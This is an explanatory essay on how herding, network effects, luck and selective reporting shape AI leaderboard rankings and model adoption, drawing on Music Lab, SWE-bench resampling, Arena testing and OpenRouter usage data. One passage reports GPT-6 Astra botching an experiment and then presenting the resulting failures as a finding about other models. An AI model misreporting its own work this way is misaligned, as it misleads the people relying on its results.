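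Most of the other participants saw counts that started at 100 to 138 for the weaker option and 7 to 9 for the better one, falsely giving the weaker option a share of about 93%. The first hundred people to see these counts chose the weaker option about half the time, and the next hundred chose it somewhat less often. In all seven cases, the better option eventually overtook the weaker one. Overall, people who saw the counts chose the weaker option between 34% and 43% of the time, barely more than people who saw none.

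This is good evidence that a popularity count can't keep an inferior option popular by itself when people can see both options. The task was undemanding, though, because participants earned a dollar whatever they answered and could judge both options in seconds. "Better" also meant only the option most people preferred when they chose alone. If most companies would misjudge an AI model in a short trial, the same process would lead them back to that misjudgment.

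### Restricted views and increasing returns

Van de Rijt's argument applies only when people can see every option, options do not lose value by being unpopular, and nobody punishes people for departing from the majority. An extra condition in the paper's appendix dropped the first assumption. Participants saw only the options that two randomly chosen predecessors had picked, and if both had picked the same one, the computer recorded that choice automatically. The weaker option locked in for two of the seven questions in this condition.

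A little algebra shows why. If option A has share s, the next person sees only A with probability s² and sees both options with probability 2s(1 − s). If people who see both choose A with probability c, the chance that the next choice goes to A is

s² + 2s(1 − s)c

This is at least s whenever c is at least one half. In the two questions that locked in, 54% and 55% of the people who had a real choice picked the weaker option, presumably because the counts influenced them. In the other five questions the figure was between 35% and 43%, so the better option should have won eventually, but that could take a very long time. With c at 40%, the crowd would have to grow about 400,000-fold before a false share of 93% fell to one half. In practice, a restricted view can therefore preserve a false lead even when most people with a free choice pick the better option.

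Network effects can also cause lock-in, even when people can see every option. The economist Brian Arthur made this argument in 1989. Standard theory expected diminishing returns, under which a technology's advantage shrinks as it spreads and its rivals remain competitive. Arthur considered technologies with increasing returns, which become more attractive with every adoption. As *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026) summarizes it, adoption then evolves towards inflexibility, or lock-in.

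Suppose 60% of companies find AI model B worth $10 a month more to them than model A, and the other 40% find A worth $10 more. They arrive one at a time in random order, and each user a model already has makes it worth another $2 a month to the next company. Once A leads by six users, its larger user base is worth an extra $12 a month, so even companies that prefer B choose A, and the lead can only grow. The chance that A reaches a lead of six before B does is 1/(1 + (0.6/0.4)^6), or about 8%. If each user adds only 50 cents, A needs a lead of 21 users, and the chance drops to about 1 in 5,000.

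In this example, every company makes the right choice for itself without misreading the evidence or deferring to the crowd, yet 8% of the time they all end up with the model that the majority liked less. Better information about the models wouldn't help, because every company already knows which one suits it. To avoid this outcome, companies would have to move together, or tools and prompts would have to work equally well with either model.

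### Popularity counts in real markets

Field experiments give some idea of how much a visible count matters when people have something at stake. Van de Rijt and colleagues (2014) randomly gave zero, one or four donations to projects on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter that had none yet. Projects given four went on to collect 8.16 times as many further donations as those given none, but only 1.91 times as many as those given one, and the second difference wasn't statistically significant. Most of the benefit therefore seems to have come from having any donation at all. Projects in the three groups were about equally likely to reach their funding goals. On the review site Epinions, four initial positive ratings raised later positive ratings by only 19% over none.

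Shen and Sood (2026), in *Social Proof is in the Pudding*, tested people whose choices are closer to those of AI adopters, namely software developers choosing Python packages, which are ready-made pieces of code. The first experiment used 622 new packages with public pages on GitHub, where developers share code and star projects they like. The researchers asked acquaintances to star 100 randomly chosen packages and bought 50 more stars for each of 25 of them. Relative to the untreated packages, the median count rose by 19 stars in the first group and by 69 in the group with bought stars. Three months later, they found no discernible effect on downloads. In the second experiment, they used a script to repeatedly download randomly chosen packages, which raised the median download count from about 20 to about 100. They again detected no effect on later downloads.

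Developers may care less about popularity than music listeners do because a bad package can break their software and they can read its code and documentation before using it. They may also know that stars can be bought. But the experiments added few stars. A package with 70 stars is still obscure, and a star can persuade only someone who has already found the page. Shen and Sood point out that the experiments lacked the statistical power to detect a few extra adoptions.

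The same study shows how observational data can mislead. In the ordinary download records, human downloads of a package predicted later human downloads, as they would if popularity attracted users. But when the researchers added downloads at random, later human downloads did not increase. The correlation in the records could also arise if packages were gaining users for some other reason, such as a good tutorial.

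These field experiments changed counts and ratings without deliberately moving anything up a ranked list. Since the ranked list made the biggest difference in Music Lab, these field experiments may understate a leaderboard's effect. Van de Rijt cites studies that found that appearing on bestseller lists and music charts modestly increased sales.

### How far AI models meet the conditions for lock-in

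None of these experiments asked people to choose an AI model, so applying them to models takes some guesswork. People can mostly access competing models, as van de Rijt's main participants could see both options. The exceptions are people whose choice someone else has made, such as an employee whose company licenses a single assistant or a user who never changes an app's default model. They can't register a preference for another model, and they resemble the participants whose two predecessors had picked the same option.

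Limited attention is more common. When a leaderboard lists hundreds of models, a reader who looks only at the top five never considers the rest. The ranked Music Lab worlds also had this problem, but better songs still gained ground in seven of the eight. Van de Rijt attributes this to neighbours in a list getting nearly equal attention, which lets a better song overtake the one above it and climb a place at a time. This would work less well for an AI model far down a usage ranking, or for one that isn't listed.

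Complementary products probably matter most for lock-in. Many companies build AI agents with ready-made frameworks, and *ADK Arena* (2026) found that the top five of 51 frameworks accounted for more than 93% of downloads. Two of the five come from Anthropic and OpenAI, which also sell models. If a framework works best with its maker's models, a company that has built on it has a reason to stay even when a better model appears elsewhere. The download figures don't measure how often this happens, and a few frameworks could dominate because they are good. Download rankings also differ from other measures of popularity. Microsoft's AutoGen was third in GitHub stars but only 13th in downloads, so a developer who chose by popularity would choose differently depending on which count they looked at.

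Increasing returns are probably weaker for AI models than for telephone networks or messaging apps. A law firm that uses a model to summarize contracts gains little when another law firm adopts it too. The firm stays with the model mainly because it has already invested in prompts, tests and staff training. These switching costs discourage existing users from leaving but, unlike increasing returns, don't draw new users to the leading model.

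Music Lab offered the same 48 songs throughout, whereas new AI models are released so often that no single model stays locked in for long. Frequent releases may also leave too little time for a false lead to be corrected, because correction depends on many more people choosing between the same options. A developer's reputation or a popular framework lasts longer than any one model, so lasting lock-in is more likely there.

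### Language models as the crowd

AI agents now make some of these choices, and they don't respond to popularity quite as people do. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, published in October 2026, Hashemi and colleagues repeated Music Lab with 13 language models as the participants. Each model played every visitor in its own set of worlds, with a different age, country and taste in music each time. Each agent saw the titles of 48 newly generated songs, picked four, read their lyrics, and decided which of the four to recommend. As in the original, some agents saw no counts, some saw counts beside titles in random order ("weak influence"), and some saw titles sorted by count ("strong influence"). The experiment used 168,480 agents.

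The researchers measured how far each world strayed from independent choice with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D = Σ p × log(p/q)

Here p is a song's share of recommendations in a world with counts, q is its share among agents who saw no counts, and the sum runs over all 48 songs. D is zero when the two sets of shares match. The language models' average D was about nine times the human figure under weak influence and about four times under strong influence.

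These multiples overstate how much further the shares moved, because for small shifts D grows roughly with the square of the shift. A ninefold divergence corresponds to shares moving about three times as far, and a fourfold divergence to about twice as far. The results for unpredictability, which the researchers measured in plain market shares, fit this. Models that answer without first reasoning at length were more than twice as unpredictable as people, while reasoning models were only modestly more unpredictable than people. Under strong influence, GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were slightly more predictable than people.

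The human worlds tended to correct themselves, while the language-model worlds mostly didn't. Under strong influence, the match between popularity and independent taste improved in some language-model worlds and worsened in others, and the average change was near zero. Early luck also mattered more than in the human worlds. In all 13 models under strong influence, the first 30 agents' choices predicted later popularity better than the songs' own appeal did. Longer runs might still have shown some correction.

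The comparison with people is rough, because the agents read lyrics instead of hearing music, recommended songs instead of downloading them, and always examined exactly four songs. Hashemi and colleagues say that only a matched experiment with people could rule out these differences as the cause. One difference may work in the other direction, because people were much more inclined than most of the language models to choose songs near the top of the list, whatever the counts. Some of the apparent human herding may therefore have been a habit of starting at the top.

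A separate experiment suggests why language models might be slow to correct a false lead. In *Herd Behavior*, Cho, Guntuku and Ungar (2025) asked language-model agents multiple-choice questions and then showed them other agents' answers. When a single peer gave the answer an agent had ranked second, the agent switched 48% of the time on average, and its accuracy on factual questions tended to fall. When agents saw how many peers backed each answer, they rarely switched if most peers agreed with them and switched far more often if most disagreed. This kind of jump around the halfway mark can sustain lock-in, and it resembles the majority-following urn much more than averaging.

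This evidence suggests that if agents choose models or tools from a usage ranking, and their choices in turn affect that ranking, an accidental early lead could last longer than it would among people. The risk seems greatest with small, cheap models, which companies are also likely to run in the largest numbers. It may be lower in real tool choice than in the song experiment, because an agent can often test whether a tool works, and a market usually contains agents built on many different models, whose errors may partly cancel out.

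Agents also respond to things unrelated to popularity, such as a tool's position in a list and the wording of its description. *Advertising to Agents* (2026) gave two language models pairs of tools with identical descriptions. Being listed first raised a tool's share of one model's choices by about 72 percentage points, while the other, a Claude model, favoured the second tool. Adding several phrases of empty praise to a description raised the tool's share by about 43 points with both models. Most models in the song experiment showed little preference for titles near the top of a list of 48, so the effect of position evidently varies with the model and the task. Where it is strong, sorting tools by past use would turn a small lead into a large one even if the agents never saw usage counts.

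Many agents don't see all the available tools. As Repantis, Gawde and colleagues (2026) explain in *How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?*, a retrieval system first decides which ones to show, sometimes out of thousands. Short lists have a benefit. In their tests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the right tool 93.1% of the time from lists whose length varied with the request, compared with 87.1% when it always saw five tools. But agents can't choose a tool that the system leaves out, however good the tool is. If past use influenced which tools made the list, the agents would be in much the same position as van de Rijt's participants who saw only what their predecessors had picked.

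## How much of a first place is chance or selective reporting

In the experiments on false popularity, researchers deliberately gave one option an undeserved lead. On a leaderboard, a model can gain such a lead by chance, or because its developer tested many versions and released the one that scored best. The more often first place is won in these ways, the more often adopters who follow the ranking choose a model because of a lead it didn't deserve.

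### Ten equal models

Suppose ten AI models are equally good, and each would solve half of all possible tasks of some kind. A benchmark tests them on 100 such tasks. Each score then has a standard error of 5 percentage points, which is roughly how far it will typically land from the model's true score of 50%. Some models get lucky, and the leaderboard puts the luckiest first. With ten models, the top score is on average 1.54 standard errors too high:

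expected top score = 50 + 1.54 × 5 = 57.7

The winner looks 7.7 points better than it is, and the last-place model looks 7.7 points worse. The winner leads the runner-up by 2.7 points on average, but a new set of 100 tasks would probably put a different model first.

Statisticians call this overstatement the winner's curse, a name that comes from auctions for oil leases, where the winning bidder was often the company that had most overestimated the amount of oil. The overstatement grows with the number of models. With 100 equal models, the top score is on average 12.5 points too high. Real differences between the models reduce it. If one of the ten models is 20 points better than the others, it comes first about 98% of the time, so its score is hardly overstated.

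The example treats the models' errors as independent, but real models answer the same tasks, so an easy set raises every score without changing the ranking. If half the variance in scores is shared this way, the overstatement falls from 7.7 points to 5.4.

### Rerunning a leaderboard 5,000 times

*SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) estimated the winner's curse on real benchmarks. Its main example is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks from 12 code repositories. In February 2026 the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard had 173 entries, each combining a model with the agent software that runs it. Two entries tied for first place with 79.2%.

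Nobody can run those entries on thousands of fresh benchmarks, so Xu and colleagues simulated fresh benchmarks from the existing results. They drew 268 of the 500 tasks at random, allowing repeats, and ranked all 173 entries on that draw. They then compared the winner's score on the draw with the same entry's score on all 500 tasks. After 5,000 draws, they calculated

overstatement = √(268/500) × average of (winner's score on the draw − its score on all 500 tasks)

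The square root scales the result down because a draw of 268 tasks is noisier than the full benchmark. Each draw keeps all the entries' results on a task together, which preserves models' tendency to fail on the same tasks.

The usual version of this method, the bootstrap, would draw 500 tasks each time. But two equally good models will nearly always finish a few tasks apart by luck, and with full-size draws the method counts too much of that gap as real. In smaller draws, the noise hides accidental gaps but not large ones. Xu and colleagues tested this on simulated benchmarks where they knew every model's true score. The winner's raw score was 1.41 points too high on average. Correcting it with full-size draws reduced the error to 0.46 points, and using smaller draws reduced it to 0.21.

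For the two tied leaders of SWE-bench Verified, the estimated overstatement is 0.9 points, which lowers their score from 79.2% to 78.3%. Their rank is less certain than their score. They came first in 30.5% and 29.0% of the draws, with ties split between the entries involved, while the third entry, which had solved just two fewer of the 500 tasks, came first in 26.4%. Both leaders ran the same model, Claude Opus 4.5, with different agent software, so comparing them doesn't help a reader choose a model.

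Xu and colleagues turned these results into a range of ranks for each entry, wide enough to hold at least 80% of its simulated finishes. Both leaders' ranges run from 1st to 6th, and those of the two entries tied for 9th place run from 5th to 21st. Xu and colleagues then formed the leading tier by working down the leaderboard and adding entries as long as all their ranges shared at least one rank. That tier has 13 entries.

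The number 13 depends on some debatable choices. If the ranges have to hold 99% of the finishes, the leading tier grows to 29 entries. If the analysis allows for tasks from the same repository tending to go well or badly together, the tier shrinks to four. That check is rough because it uses only 12 repositories, and it barely changes the estimated overstatement. Entries share a tier when 500 tasks can't reliably separate them, so they may not be equally good.

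In 2025, the top score on SWE-bench Verified rose 13 times. The median rise was 0.8 points, or four tasks, and seven of the 13 were smaller than the 0.9-point overstatement. Xu and colleagues conclude that developers who claim a record should lead by more than the winner's curse. The comparison is a little rough, because the 0.9 points describe the leaderboard of February 2026 and the earlier record-holders had also benefited from luck. Some of the seven small gains may have been real improvements, but gains that small are weak evidence of improvement.

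### Small benchmarks and clear winners

Xu and colleagues examined 14 benchmarks and estimated that the top score was overstated by between 0.09 and 3.86 points, depending on the benchmark. The estimate exceeded one point on seven benchmarks, and at least two models shared the leading tier on 12. The table lists seven of the 14 benchmarks. The Tau2 benchmarks test customer-service agents, LiveBench covers several kinds of task, and WildBench grades answers to real users' requests.

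| Benchmark | Tasks | Entries | Overstatement of top score, in points | Entries in leading tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench, instruction following | 50 | 81 | 3.86 | 19 |
| Tau2, airline | 50 | 7 | 3.07 | 5 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 300 | 14 | 1.50 | 9 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 173 | 0.90 | 13 |
| Tau2, telecom | 114 | 7 | 0.18 | 1 |
| LiveBench, pooled | 318 | 81 | 0.12 | 1 |
| WildBench | 988 | 63 | 0.09 | 2 |

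The two benchmarks with only 50 tasks have the largest overstatements, but the size of the leader's advantage also matters. The leader came first in 99% of the draws on the pooled LiveBench tasks and 94% on the telecom benchmark, because each had a real lead over its rivals. The telecom result is less certain than it looks, since its tasks fall into only three groups. When Xu and colleagues allowed results within each group to vary together, the leader's share of first places dropped to about 76%.

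Xu and colleagues also ran a more direct check that doesn't use a bootstrap. They split each benchmark in half at random, picked the winner on one half, and scored it on the other, repeating this 200 times per benchmark. The winners' scores were off by 2.38 points on average, and the correction cut this error to 0.73. Half a benchmark is noisier than a whole one, so the full leaderboards should be off by less. The correction can fall well short on very small benchmarks. On LiveBench's instruction-following tasks, the winner on one half scored 7.8 points lower on the other, and the correction accounted for only 4.6 of those points.

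When the leading models are nearly equal, the overstatement shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks. Halving it takes four times as many. For SWE-bench Verified, Xu and colleagues estimate that keeping the expected overstatement below ε points requires about

N = (25.1/ε)² tasks

The 25.1 is √500 times 1.12 points, their estimate for first place before averaging it over the two tied leaders. By this rule, a limit of one point requires 631 tasks, half a point requires 2,522, and a tenth of a point requires about 63,000. Few organizations could afford to write and grade that many realistic programming tasks, so first place on benchmarks of this kind will probably continue to depend partly on luck.

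### Testing many versions and releasing one

Resampling measures how much a result depends on which tasks a benchmark happens to contain, but it can't detect whether a developer tried 20 versions of a model and submitted the best. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) investigated that practice on Arena in *The Leaderboard Illusion*. They combined records of about two million contests from January 2024 to April 2025, covering 243 models from 42 developers. To find unreleased models, they also collected 5,800 contests from the site between January and March 2025, along with the models' replies about their identity.

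Singh and colleagues counted 27 private variants that Meta tested on Arena in the run-up to its Llama 4 release, and 10 from Google. The startup Reka had one, and academic labs had none. Meta had another 16 on Arena's separate leaderboard for models that interpret images. Arena didn't require developers to publish the scores of all these variants, and the researchers say only some developers knew they could test so many. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, whose own models compete on Arena. They disclose this and say they began the study after one of Cohere's models seemed to appear in too few contests.

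Singh and colleagues were also suspicious of rapid changes at the top of the leaderboard. A Google Gemini model took first place on November 14, 2024, an OpenAI model replaced it on November 20, and another Gemini model took the lead a day later. Because no company builds a new model in a week, they infer that developers were testing several variants at once. That is reasonable, though a company could also have finished two models in the same month.

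Picking the best of many variants raises a score partly because some variants get lucky votes and partly because some please voters more. Arena's minimum of 1,000 votes for an unreleased model gives an idea of how much luck can add. Between evenly matched models, one rating point changes the expected win rate by 0.144 percentage points. A win rate measured over 1,000 votes has a standard error of 1.58 percentage points, or 11 rating points. If a developer tested 27 identical variants with 1,000 votes each, the best would score about 22 points above its true rating. In September 2026, only 15 points separated the first model on Arena from the tenth.

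Singh and colleagues simulated the combined effect with a family of variants whose average rating was 1200. They report a gain of about 50 points for 20 variants in the main text, but about 100 points for 10 variants in a summary. These figures can't both describe the same simulation, since the best of 20 variants should score higher than the best of 10. The gain also depends heavily on how much the variants differ, which only developers know. In a second simulation, a developer with slightly weaker models overtook a stronger rival by testing several variants while the rival submitted only one.

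In March 2025, researchers entered two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a Cohere model that accepts images, on the live Arena leaderboard without telling Arena that they were the same. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 21 points, which would make two identical models differ by about 12 points on average. The 17-point gap was therefore ordinary luck, and it was enough to move a model several places.

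They also entered two different versions of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B, both serious candidates for release. The versions scored 1097 and 1059, with nine other models between them. A 38-point gap is harder to explain by luck alone, so voters probably did prefer one version. The experiment shows that the gains are possible, but it gives a poor estimate of their usual size because it included only one trial of each kind.

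### Arena's reply

Arena's organizers answered in 2025 that they published a score only for the model a developer released, not the highest score from its tests. They also argued that the process wasn't unfair just because one developer chose to test more models than another.

The new votes described in the first part of this reply greatly reduce the effect of luck, because people voting after release have no reason to repeat the lucky votes from testing. If Arena counted only votes cast after release, the 22 points in the example would disappear. If it kept the 1,000 test votes in a total of 20,000, about one point would remain. Luck from private testing can therefore do the most harm in the days after a launch, if Arena still has few votes on the model.

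The other source of the gain doesn't fade, because a variant that voters really prefer will keep its higher rating, and that rating will accurately measure what Arena's voters like. But a developer that can test 27 variants on those voters still has an advantage over one that tests a single model, and can use it to please voters in ways that other users may not care about. In a separate experiment, Singh and colleagues found that training on Arena data raised a model's results on Arena-style questions far more than on other tasks. Arena also assumes in its reply that the model on the leaderboard is the one people can get, which wasn't true of Llama 4.

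Apart from private testing, Singh and colleagues found that Arena didn't show all models equally often. On their busiest days, individual models from Google and OpenAI took part in up to 34% of contests, while no Reka model exceeded 3.3%. A model with a tenth as many votes as another has a margin of error about three times as wide, so luck affects its rank more.

Arena had also almost entirely stopped showing 205 of the 243 models, though it officially listed only 47 as retired. When many models are no longer shown, old and new models have fewer opponents in common, so comparisons between them are weaker. This affects the order lower down and across generations more than the order of two current leaders, which are often matched against each other.

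The researchers asked Arena to publish the score of every variant it tests, ban withdrawals, and cap how many variants a developer can test at once, for example at three. Arena's 2026 rules disclose private testing, which answers the complaint that only favoured developers knew of it, but they still allow multiple variants and early withdrawals. Ranking rules that resist near-copies of the same model could reduce the benefit of testing many variants, even without a cap.

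### Does the order survive a new test?

A ranking can be useful even when its scores are too high. If luck, contamination or training for the test raised every model's score by the same 10 points, the order would still be right.

The best-known evidence for this comes from image recognition. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht and colleagues built a new test set by following ImageNet's original procedure. The models' accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but their ranking stayed nearly the same. However, those models spanned years of progress and differed far more from each other than the top ten on a current leaderboard do. Across such a range, the overall ranking can hold up well even if models with similar accuracy keep swapping ranks.

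Evidence from text-embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers so that software can find similar passages, is more mixed. *The Harder Text Embedding Benchmark (HTEB)* (2026) rewrote existing test sets, for example by lengthening, summarizing or translating the texts, and ranked the models again. It measured agreement between the old and new orders with Kendall's tau:

τ = (pairs of models in the same order − pairs in reverse order) / all pairs

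The average rank correlation was 0.555 for English and 0.761 for multilingual data. Leaving ties aside, about 78% of pairs of models kept their order in English and 88% in the multilingual tests. Translating a text into another language and back changed the order least. Repeated runs of the same rewrite agreed with each other better than with the original ranking, so the changes came mainly from the new wording suiting some models better than others, not from random variation in the rewriting.

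The group of models at the top of a leaderboard may be more stable than the full ranking. *On the Robustness of Multilingual Text Embedding Rankings* (2026) ranked text embedding models by several methods and found much the same leading group each time in English, French, German and Hindi. Changing the ranking method is a weaker test than using new data, because a model that happened to suit the original tasks would do well under every method.

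These results probably apply only loosely to chatbots and agents, whose developers have stronger reasons to train for particular benchmarks. But they fit the pattern on SWE-bench Verified, where 13 of 173 entries formed a leading group and the order within that group was mostly unsettled.

### Benchmark ranks and real work

For most adopters, the new test that matters is how well a model does their own work. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into a single score called the Epoch Capabilities Index. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ranked first on the index with 166 points, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 with 164. On the software engineering benchmarks alone, Fable led by 167 to 164. A programmer who followed the overall index would have picked the model with the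 lower software engineering score. More testing would not have fixed this, because the overall order came from averaging over different skills.

Epoch has also tested models on its own staff's work. The October 2026 round gave six models 11 tasks, ranging from graphic design to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). A model's score is the share of listed requirements it met, and the same list would apply to a human employee (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for the lead with 65%.

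All of those tasks would still have needed correction or been sent back. In one, GPT-6 Astra had to run a small experiment on other AI models but gave them too few tokens, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented those failures as a finding about the models. A benchmark with a fixed answer key would rarely catch this kind of mistake.

A new round followed in November, after both companies had released new versions. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of six models met Epoch's standard for employees. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were roughly tied at the top of Epoch's index, but on Epoch's tasks Astra averaged 65% and Fable scored 17 points higher. This error is the opposite of the winner's curse, because the index showed a tie between two models that one employer found quite different.

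The 17-point average gap between the two models is itself a noisy measurement. If the gap varied across tasks with a standard deviation of 30 points, its average over 11 tasks would have a standard error of about 9, so 17 points would be suggestive but not conclusive. The tasks also reflect what one research group needs and how its staff judge quality.

Another benchmark built from professional work ranked the models differently. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, used 206 tasks from 11 fields, including chip design, law, finance and biology. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall, though they judged it bad at software engineering. Both results could be right, since a research group that needs charts and short articles may be better off with a different model than a company that designs chips.

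### Which ranks are arbitrary

A leaderboard can show how much of its order to believe by giving each model a range of ranks. *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* (2026) describes a way to do this from pairwise comparisons. For each model, one counts the rivals that are significantly better and the rivals that are significantly worse:

best plausible rank = 1 + number of significantly better models

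worst plausible rank = number of models − number of significantly worse models

The comparisons need a stricter test than the usual 5% one for all the ranges to be right at once. Ten models make 45 pairs, and even if all ten were equal, testing each pair at the 5% level would produce about two false differences on average.

In Arena's September 2026 ranking, Claude Fable 5 led Claude Opus 4.6 by 2 points, which could easily be luck. If each of the top models had a margin of error of about 5 points, a rough test is that two ratings would have to differ by more than √(5² + 5²), or about 7 points, before luck became an unlikely explanation. Luck is a poor explanation for the 15 points between first and tenth place, though, because ten equal models with those margins would typically span only about 8 points. Voters therefore preferred some of the ten to others, if only slightly.

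The 109-point gap in front-end web development, by contrast, was more than four times its margin of error, so a reader could trust that order as a measure of voters' preferences. A reader could also trust the leader's position on the pooled LiveBench tasks, and the difference between SWE-bench Verified's leading tier and the entries far below it. The order among entries with similar scores is often arbitrary, and first place is arbitrary whenever other entries score close to the leader, as they did on most of the benchmarks that Xu and colleagues examined.

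A model's rank may not hold for a particular user, even if more testing would confirm it. *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* (2026) therefore estimates the range of ranks a model is likely to get on a new task of the same general kind as those in the leaderboard. It does this by calculating the model's range on each existing task and combining the results. A model that comes second on every task would get a narrow range, and one that alternates between first and tenth would get a wide one, even if their average scores were equal. For a company about to try a model on its own documents, this range is more useful than the published rank if those documents resemble the benchmark's tasks.

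## Whether people who choose models follow the rankings

An arbitrary first place matters little unless people act on it. The main evidence on whether they do is one small set of interviews and some very large counts of tokens and downloads. The counts record what people used but not why they chose it.

### Eight researchers and their colleagues

For *The Trust Paradox*, Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin of the University of Waterloo interviewed eight computer scientists about how they pick models. Three worked on natural language processing (the branch of AI that deals with text), two on human–computer interaction, two on systems and privacy, and one in another field. Six were graduate students and two postdoctoral researchers.

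Seven of the eight participants relied mainly on recommendations from labmates, social media and experts they trusted. One estimated that recommendations accounted for 90% of their usage. A systems researcher had picked ChatGPT because it was the first model to catch on in the lab. Seven also tried models themselves. Once participants found a model that was good enough, they tended to keep it for later projects. Five had known little or nothing about leaderboards before the study.

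The conclusion that all eight used rankings as a rough filter, despite distrusting them, goes further than the researchers' tally of the transcripts. In that tally, only three people used a leaderboard as a filter, and six were sceptical of leaderboards but used them anyway. The five who barely knew of leaderboards can hardly have relied on them. The interviewers also showed everyone a short visual guide to the types of leaderboard, so some participants may have been judging rankings they had only just learned about.

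The interviewers recruited the eight people through one university department and then through people's contacts, and people who pass on invitations to each other may well pass on the same advice about models. Even if the sample had been random, seven out of eight would be consistent with a true share of anywhere from 47% to almost 100%, and five out of eight with anywhere from 24% to 91%. None of the eight was buying for a company, and they may also have been wrong about what influenced them, as people often are.

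### Rankings at second hand

Relying on colleagues doesn't put a person beyond a leaderboard's influence, because the colleagues may have read one. Suppose 1,000 people choose a model. Fifty take whichever model ranks first, 150 run their own tests, and the other 800 each copy a random colleague who chose earlier. A survey would find that only 5% follow the ranking. But every copied choice leads back, sometimes through several people, to someone who either read the ranking or ran a test. On average, the share of all choices that come from the ranking is therefore

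50 / (50 + 150) = 25%

If a different model had ranked first, about 250 people would have chosen differently, and 200 of them might never have seen a leaderboard.

Peer advice can reduce herding or make it worse, depending on what colleagues tell each other. Someone who says that a model failed on the lab's own test data is passing on evidence, as the companies in the cascade example did when they published their test results. A colleague's work also tends to be more like one's own than a stranger's is. But several participants waited until other people were using a new model before they tried it, which could help start a cascade. The interviews don't show how the trusted colleagues had formed their own opinions.

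### What OpenRouter's traffic shows

Usage records cover far more people than interviews can. In *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, Raman, Fang and Chen (2026) compared Arena ratings with daily traffic on OpenRouter from January 2025 to September 2026. They matched 213 of the 408 models in OpenRouter's data to models on Arena, and those 213 had processed 71.3% of the tokens.

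Raman and colleagues found that models within 150 points of Arena's leader accounted for 70% of the tokens they observed. It isn't quite clear whether this is a share of all tokens or only of those they could match. They say they treated unmatched tokens as falling outside the 150 points, which suggests a share of all tokens. In that case, nearly all the matched traffic went to models near the leader. If they meant 70% of the matched tokens, those models handled about half of all traffic.

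Either way, OpenRouter's customers mostly use models that Arena's voters rate highly. But the 150-point band is wide enough that, by Arena's formula, the leader would beat a model at the bottom of it about 70% of the time. The top ten models in September 2026 were only 15 points apart, so a customer could ignore their order and still be counted as choosing a highly rated model. It has also become easier for a model to fall within the band, because the gap between first and fiftieth place shrank by 66% between July 2024 and September 2026.

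Raman and colleagues also measured how widely customers spread their use. They calculated the effective number of models from each model's share of tokens, s:

effective number = 1 / (s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²)

The sum in the denominator is the Herfindahl index, a standard measure of market concentration. If four models have 25% each, the sum is 4 × 0.0625, or 0.25, and the effective number is 4. If one has 70% and the others 10% each, the sum is 0.52 and the effective number is 1.9. Four models are still in use, but the market is about as concentrated as one split equally between two.

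Between January 2025 and August 2026, the effective number of models on OpenRouter rose 2.4-fold and the effective number of developers 2.7-fold. This is good evidence against the idea that leaderboards will lead everyone to use whatever ranks first, but weaker evidence against herding in general. If customers split evenly among five rankings and each group chose a different model, the effective number of models would be five even though every customer had followed a ranking. OpenRouter's customers may also have become more varied in that time, and some of the traffic comes from software that selects a model automatically.

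Among models that are already popular, a higher score doesn't seem to bring much more use. The Stochastic Parrot's *Smartest isn't most used* (2026), an automated statistical analysis, found no detectable relationship between 26 models' scores on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks, and their OpenRouter traffic over 30 days in October and early November 2026. The highest-scoring model, Claude Opus 5.5, came fifth in use. The most used, GLM-5.3-Flash, processed twice as many tokens as Opus 5.5 despite scoring below the median.

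This result is limited by its sample, which includes only models that had reached OpenRouter's daily top 50. A low-scoring model could get in only if it had some other attraction, such as a low price. Unpopular low-scoring models are missing, and including them might have revealed a relationship between score and use. The estimate is also imprecise, since a score ten points higher could go with anything from half as many tokens to one and a half times as many.

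### What downloads count

Downloads from Hugging Face cover many more models than OpenRouter's traffic. A few models would dominate these downloads even if every user chose independently, because most models on the site never had much chance of finding an audience. Bhandari, Chen and Gao (2025), in *Forecasting Open-Weight AI Model Growth on HuggingFace*, found that 249 of 714,018 models, or 0.035%, received 80% of all downloads. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning From the Best*, counted about 967,000 entries that had been on the site for at least six months and were large enough to contain a real model. About 93% of these had at most one like.

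Software makes many of the downloads. vLLM, a program for running language models, downloads a small, old model called OPT-125M whenever its developers test their code. Small models are convenient for such tests, so their download counts can rise without anyone using them for real work. But a large company that downloads a model once and runs it on its own servers may add only one to the count, however many customers it serves.

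The table shows some examples counted in three ways. The raw count includes every request for a model's files, while the de-duplicated count includes at most one download per user per model per day.

| What happens in a year | Raw downloads | De-duplicated downloads | OpenRouter tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company downloads a model once and answers 80,000 customers a day | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| A test program fetches a model 20 times a day | 7,300 | 365 | 0 |
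| A programmer sends a model a million tokens through OpenRouter | 0 | 0 | 1 million |

Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, used de-duplicated counts to study 2.2 billion downloads of 851,000 models between June 2020 and August 2025. The main results count a download only if the model was less than a year old, to exclude old programs that keep fetching outdated models. This also excludes people who stay with an old model out of habit or because their tools depend on it, and their downloads would be the evidence that a model had locked in its users.

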